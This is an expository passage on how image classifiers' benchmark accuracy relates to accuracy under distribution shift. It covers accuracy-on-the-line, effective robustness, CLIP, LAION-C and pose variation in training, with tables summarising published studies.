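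The line is straight only if the axes are rescaled. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model at 95% has much less room to improve than one at 50%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore converts accuracies with the probit function. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale in a similar way.

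The fitted line is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under the shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + b,

where a is the slope and b the intercept. The table shows the predictions of an invented line with a = 1 and b = −0.7.

| Standard accuracy | Its probit | Probit minus 0.7 | Predicted accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 56% | 24 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.58 | 72% | 18 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.94 | 83% | 12 points |
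| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 95% | 4 points |

All four models lie on the same line, yet the accuracy loss shrinks from 24 points to 4. If a newer model loses less accuracy than an older one, the entire difference may therefore come from its higher standard accuracy.

### Effective robustness

To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its standard accuracy. In the invented example, a model with 80% standard accuracy and 65% under the shift has about 9 points of effective robustness, because the line predicts 56%. A model with 90% standard accuracy and 72% under the shift has none, but the buyer should still prefer it because it is right more often under the new conditions.

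Making a model worse can even give it high effective robustness. Suppose the model with 90% standard accuracy and 72% accuracy under new conditions had half of its answers replaced with random guesses among 1,000 categories. Its accuracies would fall to about 45% and 36%. The line predicts only about 20% for a model with 45% standard accuracy, so the degraded model would have almost 16 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues use this kind of mixture to show that models off the line are easy to construct.

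Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when a technique is applied to a given model. It would be −36 points for the random guesses. The distinction also matters for real techniques such as adversarial training, which trains a model on images containing tiny alterations calculated to mislead it. On one of the video collections, Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst frame among the neighbours of each chosen frame. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the technique lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

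Robustness to digital corruptions was a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs. Among nonstandard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor than the average over all corruptions, but models trained on images with altered brightness had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

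### Which shifts produce a line?

Miller and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, and looked for a linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy under new conditions in a wider range of tasks. Many of their tests start from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten categories. The table gives some of their results, with R² calculated on the probit scale.

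| Original images | New images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of its collection procedure | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same categories from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with digital fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with altered brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
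| Rendered YCB objects | Other surface textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind usually moved it along the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy under new conditions.

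The high R² in the YCB result is not evidence about unfamiliar viewpoints, because the researchers sampled the object's pose and the camera's position in the same way for both test sets. The sets differed in the texture of the surface beneath the object. The models estimated the object's position and orientation from a rendered picture, and an estimate counted as correct if it misplaced the object's points by less than 10% of the object's diameter on average.

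The wildlife cameras differ in angle, lighting and background. The lower R² for their images may partly reflect measurement error, since the score gives every species equal weight and many species had ten or fewer test images. Models pretrained on ImageNet also followed a different line from those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles may have made these models less sensitive to viewpoint, but they didn't test this.

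### Predicting the ranking and predicting the loss

If the slope is positive, the line preserves the order of the models, so the buyer can pick the one with the highest standard accuracy without knowing the exact slope or intercept. The size of the loss is harder to predict because it depends on both, and they differ between shifts. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, 67% on ImageNetV2 and 29% on ObjectNet's shared categories. Models follow a line in both comparisons, but the buyer can't tell from the 78.3% which line applies to a new camera.

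The ranking is also less certain than an R² of 0.95 suggests, because R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose the models' probits under the shift have a standard deviation of 0.5. With an R² of 0.95, the typical distance from the line is 0.5 × √0.05 ≈ 0.11, or about 4.5 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. That distance is small compared with the gap between AlexNet and a modern network, but it can easily reverse the order of two good models whose standard accuracies differ by one point. With an R² of 0.996, the typical distance would be about 1.3 points.

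### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for a simplified case with two equally common categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is a list x of d numbers that follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. The probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which is the distance from a category's average image to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations.

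Under the new conditions, the mean μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last term could move classifiers off the line by different amounts, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. For 100,000 dimensions this is roughly 0.003, so unless β/(γσ) is large, all linear classifiers lie very near a line with slope α/γ. If the categories move closer together (α = 0.7) and their spread stays the same (γ = 1), a classifier with 90% standard accuracy falls to about 82% under the new conditions. The line passes through the origin, so this account doesn't explain an intercept such as −0.7.

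The argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. It fails if someone chooses the shift's direction after examining the model, as in searches for the worst viewpoint. It can also fail if the model's earlier training data contained information about the shift, because θ and Δ are then no longer independent. CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, lies above the line for ImageNet models on several shifts.

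Differences in the spread of features can also disrupt the linear trend between benchmark accuracy and accuracy under new conditions. For example, one classifier might rely on a feature with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another on a fainter feature with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both are right 84% of the time. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%, because the noise is much larger relative to the faint feature. If the noise were proportional to each feature's spread, both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy.

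Miller and colleagues tested their explanation by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. With noise of equal strength in every direction, a linear fit between accuracy on the original and noisy images had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images. This supports their explanation, although the corruptions in ImageNet-C produced straighter lines than those in CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent set for CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

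### Tissue samples, selected images and rotated objects

Benchmark scores predicted accuracy poorly when models had to sort microscope images of tissue into those with and without tumour. Models that were right on 95% of images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The hospitals stained and imaged the tissue differently. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it.

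Some of the variation may come from the test set. Its 85,054 images were patches from only ten slides, so a model that has trouble with one slide can get thousands of similar patches wrong. Accuracy also became less predictable when Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures. Test pictures from a single new camera could cause the same problem because they share an angle, a background and a lens.

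The way test images are selected can also make the relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy under new conditions nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A line fitted to the weaker models would have predicted almost no improvement among the stronger ones. The same could happen with a set of camera angles chosen because one model failed on them.

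Unusual poses are a more direct test of viewpoint. Abbas and Deny found that robustness on ImageNetV2 and on videos of real objects does not always carry over to their rotated objects. Networks trained only on images from ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories clustered at low accuracy on unusual poses, although their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 83.4%. Two versions of Noisy Student EfficientNet, trained by the same method on the same images, scored 86.9% and 88.4% on ImageNet. The higher-scoring version outperformed all the other networks on rotated objects, but the other was only about as accurate as many networks trained on far fewer images. *PUG* also found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on its rendered poses. Both studies are small, with 17 object models in the first and 11 networks in the second, but they give reason not to assume that the line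 found for ObjectNet applies to every change of viewpoint.

### When a higher score predicts lower accuracy

If models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under new conditions, that would be worse for the buyer than no relationship, because the model with the highest benchmark score would then tend to do poorly. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this result by combining a shortcut with wrong labels. They trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is less than five, gave each digit a colour that partly predicts its label, and mislabelled some images. They trained every network until it reproduced all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The shifted test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher standard accuracy also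 had higher shifted accuracy, but when many were wrong, they had lower shifted accuracy.

The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. They corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5, and the relationship was again negative for networks that had memorised the training set. It was weakly positive when the networks had not fully memorised the wrong labels, and positive when there were no wrong labels. The negative relationship in this experiment therefore required both wrong labels and memorisation.

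A network can't learn a wrong label from the features that define the category, since these point to the right one. It has to use irrelevant details that happen to distinguish the image, and those details may change under new conditions. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If the shift on average pushes against the weights on k irrelevant features, an image that was correctly classified becomes misclassified with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

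Γ = k(τg − C/k)² / (2s²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on these features, g is the average push against them, s measures the randomness of the shift, and C is the classifier's highest score for any image of that category. The result assumes C ≤ τgk. With τ = M = s = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 5, the bound is about 46% for 20 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. In simulations with wrong labels, larger training sets raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

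A probability of 0.5 is extreme compared with ImageNet's error rate, since its makers found only 0.3% of labels wrong in their check. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ImageNet models behave this way. Labels collected automatically from the web may contain more errors.

Another possibility is that lines are common because researchers rarely test the shifts that would break them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass and camels by the sand. Suppose this shortcut works for 90% of the benchmark's photographs, while a second model that uses the animal's shape is right on 85% under all conditions. A new camera that changes only the sharpness may leave both scores unchanged, so the first model is still more accurate. If the new photographs show 90% of the cows on sand and 90% of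 the camels on grass, the first model's accuracy falls to 10%.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) shows theoretically that a test is suitable for detecting shortcuts if the misleading correlation is reversed or becomes weak enough in the new images. It reports that benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the new ones. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) then examined leading benchmarks for distribution shift and found that the two accuracies still fall along a line in most of them. It concludes that these benchmarks are probably unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts.

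ObjectNet is a difficult case for this argument because its random rotations and rooms weaken such shortcuts, yet the accuracy of standard ImageNet models on it follows a line when plotted against their ImageNet accuracy. Perhaps the models all rely on familiar angles and surroundings to a similar extent, so removing these cues lowers every model's accuracy without changing their ranking. Randomising also removes the correlation between these cues and the object's class without reversing it. A line on ObjectNet is therefore compatible with heavy use of shortcuts.

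Models with higher standard accuracy can also do worse on some kinds of images, even when overall accuracy on the new test set rises with standard accuracy. Suppose half of a test set shows objects from the side and half from above. One model scores 50% from the side and 40% from above, and a second model with higher standard accuracy scores 75% and 35%. Overall accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, but the first model would be better for a ceiling-mounted camera because it is more accurate from above.

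Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the shifted test images on which higher standard accuracy predicted lower accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of those images. A search over many images will find some such subsets by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for all of these, because they are large and their images have recognisable content in common. The buyer's pictures may well be such a subset, since they were all taken from one position.

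### Do ImageNet gains carry over to practical tasks?

People often fine-tune a model trained on ImageNet, which means they continue training it on labelled images of their own task. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to the new camera, so ImageNet accuracy might matter less than it does for an unadapted model. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 kinds of network, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers only the networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task, scored from 0 to 100, for each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy.

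| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife-camera images | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retina images | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored, on average, about one point higher on the wildlife images and almost no higher on four of the tasks. The trends look much stronger when AlexNet and similarly weak networks are included, as correlations usually do over a wider range. But someone choosing a model today would not consider AlexNet, so the comparison without these networks is more useful.

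The networks still had room to improve on the retina images, which come from different clinics and cameras, when the gains from higher ImageNet scores stopped. Fang and colleagues compared their networks with the entries in a public competition, where the winner scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians. Stronger alterations of colour and geometry alone had added about 0.03. With larger images, additional training data and more varied alterations of the images, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152, which has a higher ImageNet score, reached 0.890.

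Earlier work found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 had been collected from the web. ImageNet accuracy may therefore predict success on other web photographs better than on pictures from specialised cameras. However, the wildlife experiment did not test networks on new cameras, because its training and test images came from the same locations.

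### Fitting the line without labels

Predicting the size of a loss requires estimating the line's slope and intercept. The direct way is to label images from the new condition and score several models that differ in standard accuracy. With 1,000 independent images, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Scoring more models doesn't remove this error, because they are all tested on the same images and an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores.

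Once the buyer has these labels, scoring the chosen model directly is simpler. The line is more useful for models that the buyer can't run on the images, or as a baseline for judging whether a training technique adds robustness. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line for shifts similar to those that have produced one, but a line from another camera may have a different slope and intercept.

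Agreement-based methods estimate the accuracy line from unlabelled images. Agreement is the share of images to which two models give the same label, so measuring it doesn't require the correct labels. According to Sanyal and colleagues, earlier research found that agreement between neural networks under a shift correlates with their agreement on standard images, a pattern called "agreement-on-the-line". The agreement line can replace the accuracy line if the two have nearly the same slope and intercept.

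Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of the benchmark's images and 56% of the new ones, and another pair on 90% and 72%. Both pairs fall on the invented line with slope 1 and intercept −0.7. A model with 85% accuracy on the benchmark would then have a predicted accuracy of about 63% under the new camera. The calculation uses the benchmark's existing labels and requires none for the new images.

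Agreement can be misleading because models can agree on a wrong answer. All the networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, and such shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. On the tissue images, accuracy did not follow a line, so agreement could not be used to estimate one. Without any labels from the new condition, the buyer can't check whether the agreement and accuracy lines coincide. Even a small labelled sample would reveal a large discrepancy. With 100 independent images, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to easily distinguish a true accuracy of 40% from a predicted 63%.

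## Does training on more or more varied images close the gap?

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to models trained on ImageNet, and a model trained on other images may not fall on them. CLIP was one of the first to fall far above them. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). If its advantage comes from the size or variety of that collection, gathering more images might also help the buyer of the ceiling-mounted camera.

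### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each outputs a list of numbers. During training, the program takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. The penalty for image i is

−ln( exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN)) ),

which is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. With similarities of 5 for its own caption and 2 and 1 for two others, the penalty is about 0.07. A second penalty treats each caption in the same way.

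To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes each label as a short caption, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories.

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet models on seven other test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches and frames from videos. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other sets by up to 75%. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

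Radford and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to CLIP's image encoder with ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with roughly three years of progress. But average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly, with a drop of 3.8 points on ObjectNet. The only clear gain among those sets was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had followed ImageNet's procedure.

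The encoder stayed the same in this experiment, so the same encoder can support a more or a less robust classifier, depending on how the last layer is fitted. CLIP's accuracy on new images hardly changed, but almost all of its effective robustness disappeared because its higher ImageNet score raised the accuracy that the line predicts. The buyer would benefit from the extra 9.2 points on ImageNet only if the camera took pictures much like ImageNet's.

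### Captions or training images?

CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, training with captions, classifying with captions, and the loss function that compares images with captions. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because adding more images of the same kind usually just moves a model along the line.

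To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and ordinary labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, so the team used the original web addresses to recover their titles, descriptions and tags. They found text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images, and 94% of these texts included the name of the image's category. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once with the captions and CLIP's loss function and once with the labels and the usual loss function.

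The models trained on captions followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions gave no noticeable robustness when the images were the same. However, the caption-trained models had low accuracy. The one trained on the fullest captions reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, while zero-shot CLIP reaches about 76% on ImageNet. The comparison would therefore have missed any advantage that appears only in accurate models.

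In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language from training. They first trained an encoder on 15 million photographs from a collection called YFCC, without their captions. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, used the matches as labels and discarded the rest of the text. This simple procedure matched the accuracy of CLIP's training method on the same collection.

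They conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on a diverse collection without labelling it consistently. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) addresses the same question and, judging by its title, reaches the opposite conclusion.

Even if Fang and colleagues are right that diversity helps, their experiments can't identify which kind of variety matters, because they compared whole collections of images that differ in viewpoint, lighting, cameras, backgrounds and artistic style. For example, a collection with more drawings and paintings could make a model better at recognising sketches but still contain few images of kettles from above.

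### When a new condition is no longer new

Whether a set of images is a distribution shift for a model depends on what the model was trained on. Sketches are a shift for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a collection of web images contains many of them. A model trained on web images can therefore score well on a test made for ImageNet models without being any better at handling kinds of images missing from its own training data.

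Test images are most obviously familiar to a model when its training set contains copies of them. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of images from 35 test sets. On average, 3.2% of a test set's images had a near-copy, and removing those images from the test set rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet's images can't have had any, because ObjectNet was released after the training data was assembled. So copies don't explain CLIP's results on ObjectNet, although the training data may still contain many similar pictures of other objects.

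CLIP can perform poorly on images unlike those in its training data. Zero-shot CLIP recognised 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple classifier applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling these digits in CLIP's training data. They suspect that CLIP does little to solve the problem of generalisation and instead relies on a training set so large that few test images are new to it.

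A large collection contains many examples of even rare conditions. If 0.1% of the images in both ImageNet and a collection of 400 million showed an object from above, ImageNet's training set would have about 1,280 such images, or one to two per category, and the larger collection would have 400,000. But adding more images alone doesn't raise effective robustness, so the mix probably has to change too.

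To measure how much a model relies on familiar images, researchers can remove them from the training set and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have done this with images similar to the test sets and with whole visual domains. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) write in *LAION-C* that this work shows that test sets defined by artistic style overlap with LAION-400M, so these sets no longer test how a model trained on such data handles unfamiliar conditions.

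### LAION-C

Li and colleagues make the same argument about ImageNet-C. By searching LAION for terms such as "blur" and "noise", they easily found images that look like ImageNet-C's corruptions. Instead of removing familiar images from the training data, they made test images that the web is unlikely to contain. They altered photographs from ImageNet's validation set in six ways, each at five levels of strength:

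- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much brighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

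They grouped 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In a laboratory experiment, nineteen people also had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two seconds to choose a category. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five levels.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
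|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
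| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. EVA-G and ViT-H are large transformers that were trained first on larger collections and then on ImageNet's labels. The difference between them and ResNet-50 is much larger on LAION-C than on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 scored 81.2%, EVA-G 89.8% and ViT-H 88.6%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images, and that their improvement doesn't come only from seeing familiar ones. The results partly support this, since ViT-H scored about 51% on vertical lines without training on them. But when they trained ViT-H further on images with the same six distortions, its accuracy rose to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The distorted images had therefore contained enough information for the model to reach these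 higher scores, and familiarity with the distortions added 35 to 42 points.

More training images didn't always help. A mid-sized transformer trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, scored 47.1%. Both were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (85.4% and 85.5%). The two models also differ in how finely they divide the image and in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that LAION is the worse training set.

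The models' advantage over people comes only from the last three distortions in the table. On the first three, the best person did at least slightly better than every model listed. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models still choose the right category by taking a shortcut, using the background that remains visible. Error consistency between models and people was no higher than about 0.45, so models and people often failed on different pictures.

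The choice of distortion levels also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues adjusted each distortion so that, at its highest level, either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than chance. Different levels would change the averages and perhaps the ranking of people and models.

LAION-C is useful for testing how models handle images unlike their training data, but its distortions don't reproduce ordinary changes in viewpoint, lighting or camera. Ordinary cameras don't produce mosaics, and only the checkerboard distortion, with its abrupt changes in brightness, resembles a lighting problem. Doing well on LAION-C therefore doesn't show that a model will recognise objects from unusual viewpoints, such as a chair seen from above.

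### What happens when the training images vary in pose?

Web collections are too large for anyone to record the viewpoint and lighting of every image. For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) created a smaller dataset in which they controlled both. They rendered 50 objects from each of 54 categories and varied five factors: the object's pose, position and size, the colour of the light, and the background. The dataset has more than 7 million images, in which one, two or all five factors vary.

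Researchers took 11 pretrained models, including CLIP, and either fitted a new last layer or fine-tuned all the weights on images with ordinary settings, such as upright objects, then tested the models on new objects. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was 82.7% under ordinary settings. It fell by 50.0 percentage points when the pose changed, 22.1 with a new background, 20.2 with a new size, 6.4 with a new position and 3.2 with a new colour of light.

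The small effect of light that Ibrahim and colleagues found applies only to its colour, because they didn't vary its brightness. Models did very badly when the brightness changed in PUG's rendered images. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training programs commonly shift the position and colours of an image by editing its pixels, but can't turn an object to reveal its other side.

Larger pretraining sets helped only a little with pose. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four types of network, each in one version pretrained on ImageNet's usual 1.2 million images and another pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about twelve times as many. They call the ImageNet-21k versions substantially more robust. After fine-tuning, however, the average loss for pose was 47.7 points in those versions, compared with 50.4 in the others.

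They also tested zero-shot CLIP, which had no training on their rendered objects. The original version scored 30.1% under ordinary settings and 16.0% when the pose varied. A version trained on 2 billion LAION images, five times as many as the original, scored 31.9% and 15.9%. Both versions scored low even under ordinary settings, probably because the rendered objects or their category names suited CLIP poorly. The comparison still suggests that training on more web images of the usual kind doesn't necessarily reduce the loss from unusual poses.

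Showing the models varied poses worked much better. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the 11 fine-tuned models as the share of training objects shown in many poses increases. The other objects appear only in the ordinary pose.

| Training objects shown in many poses | Accuracy in the ordinary pose | Accuracy in varied poses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 32.7 |
| 5% | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| 25% | 82.7 | 57.5 |
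| 50% | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 75% | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| 95% | 72.8 | 68.7 |

The gap between the two columns shrinks from 50 points to about 4, mostly because accuracy in varied poses rises by 36 points, but also because accuracy in the ordinary pose falls by about 10. The fall is less certain than the rise. Most of the individual scores in the ordinary pose are multiples of 1/54, so they probably come from one test image per category and have a standard error of about 5 points each. But ten of the 11 models were less accurate in the ordinary pose at the 95% setting than at the 5% setting, and the other stayed the same.

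Whether the trade is worth it depends on how many of the images the model will process show unusual poses. If only 5% do, the models with 25% varied objects would average 81.4% and those with 95% only 72.6%. If half do, the averages are 70.1% and 70.8%. Training a model on every possible angle may therefore sacrifice accuracy for unneeded robustness when the camera's position makes unusual poses rare.

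A small amount of variety in training can also lower accuracy. Fine-tuned models trained without varied lighting were right on about 79% of images with an unusual colour of light. When 5% of the training objects appeared under many colours, accuracy fell to 48%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting. One possible reason is that an object shown under many colours supplies far more training images than one shown under a single colour, so the models adapt mostly to those few objects. Accuracy recovered when more of the objects were shown under many colours.

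Varying several factors together during training improved robustness to pose changes more than varying any single factor other than pose. When half of the objects varied in one factor, the loss from the other factors changed by 1 to 3 points on average, and robustness to pose improved least. But when Ibrahim and colleagues varied all five factors, it improved most. Someone collecting training images for a new camera should therefore probably turn the objects and change their size, position and background.

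### Does variety in one category help another?

Photographing every kind of object from every angle would be expensive. A network that learned from pickups and chairs how objects look when turned might also recognize turned teapots, even if it had seen teapots only from the side. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by choosing a random half of the 54 categories and varying one factor for half of the objects in each. The other 27 categories appeared only in ordinary settings.

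After fine-tuning, the models were much less accurate on varied images from the second group than on those from the first. The gap was 60 points for pose and averaged 50 points across the five factors. It was 50 points even for the colour of the light, which had lowered accuracy by only 3 points when no category varied in training.

The networks may have learned to use unusual settings as a clue to the category. If only 27 categories ever appear in blue light, a network can treat blue light as evidence for one of those 27, and it will then misclassify a blue-lit teapot if teapots are not among them. The varied categories may also have had more training images, which would push uncertain answers towards them. In either case, the result is weaker evidence about whether a network can transfer what it learned about turning than the size of the drop suggests.

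The loss was smaller only for categories very close in meaning to one with varied training images, and largest for the least similar categories. Ibrahim and colleagues measured similarity by category name, not shape, so their experiment can't show whether varied images of watering cans would help a model recognize teapots, which have a similar shape.

In an intermediate case, the training set includes every category from several angles, but not from all. Ten categories and ten viewpoints make 100 pairings, of which the training set covers only some. A network might be trained on pickups from the front and teapots from above, then tested on pickups from above. Unlike the previous test, this one can be arranged so that no viewpoint is limited to one group of categories.

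In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan and colleagues tested convolutional networks, the family that includes the ResNets, on pairings of object category and viewpoint that were missing from the training set. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise two of the findings. Networks did better on unseen pairings when the training set contained more of the other pairings, and separate networks for naming an object and judging its rotation did better than a shared one. The second result makes sense if the two tasks need different representations.

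Both studies, which used controlled images, suggest that it is safer to spread a limited number of extra photographs over all the categories than to photograph a few categories from every side. Web collections can't guarantee such a spread, because people photograph some kinds of object from many angles and others from very few.

### Later models

Training sets have continued to grow since CLIP. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models, released between 2021 and 2025, on 560 concepts in seven groups, including one for viewpoint and scale and one for changes in the environment. They collected images from web searches and image generators and removed any that resembled common categories.

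They count an image as recognised if its similarity to the right phrase exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. The model doesn't have to rank the right phrase above the others, so the scores aren't ordinary accuracy and aren't comparable with those on ObjectNet.

A larger training set could make a considerable difference. MetaCLIP recognised 62.6% of the images when trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 79.0% when the same type of network was trained on the full collection. But later models weren't always better. On average, models released in 2022 recognised 73.6% of the images, compared with 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025.

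The drop in 2023 is partly due to which models were included. Two of that year's 16 models scored 1.3% and 25.1%, and without them the average would be 70.0%. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 also depends heavily on model selection, because it includes only three models from 2024 and four from 2025. Still, recognition fell between those two years in five of the seven groups, including the one for viewpoint and scale and the one for changes in the environment. Luo and colleagues didn't photograph the same objects under different conditions, so a lower score in the viewpoint group may also reflect harder concepts or images.

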